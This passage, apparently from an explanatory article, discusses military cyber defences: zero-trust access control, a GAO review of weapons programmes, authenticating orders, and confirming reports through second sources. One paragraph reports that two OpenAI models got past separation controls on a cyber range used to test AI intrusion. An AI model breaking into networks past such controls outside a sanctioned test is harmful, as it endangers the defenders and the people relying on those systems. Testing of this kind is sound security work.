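Zero trust, the strategy of verifying every request for access, aims to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. For example, a supply clerk's stolen password might expose supply records but not the ship's radar reports, which the clerk's job doesn't require.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy set a deadline of the end of September 2027 for its organisations to reach a basic "target level" of zero trust. Most of the weapons programmes that GAO examined in 2026 did not report using zero trust, and it may not suit all of them. Old equipment may not have the computing power for the constant checks it requires, and a missile crew can't wait for a server to confirm their identity over a jammed radio link.

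The Zero Energy cyber range had some similar controls, and two of OpenAI's models still got through. Nobody was responding to alarms, so the range did not fairly test a complete zero-trust network, but the result does suggest that separation alone won't stop the best models. The main value of separation may be to slow an intruder down and give defenders more chances to notice the attack, which helps only if they are monitoring the network.

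#### People who check orders

The oldest of these defences is to have people authenticate orders. American nuclear crews compare the codes in a launch message with codes they keep in sealed packets, and no one can carry out the order alone. Conventional forces can authenticate orders with a challenge and a reply from a printed table. Either method is safer than recognising a commander's voice, now that AI can imitate voices.

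Authentication protects against forged orders, but not against false information that leads a commander to give a genuine order. To catch false information, the commander needs a second source, such as drone footage of a reported missile launcher or a call to a ship over a separate radio. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends treating digital reports as one source among several and confirming critical ones through other channels.

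Forces can introduce these checks without knowing the attacker's methods or rewriting any software. But the checks take time. A crew that confirms every target may let a mobile launcher escape, and the Pentagon is connecting its sensors and weapons largely to save that time. Commanders could require confirmation only for the decisions that are hardest to reverse, but crews would have to practise it often enough to keep doing it under pressure.
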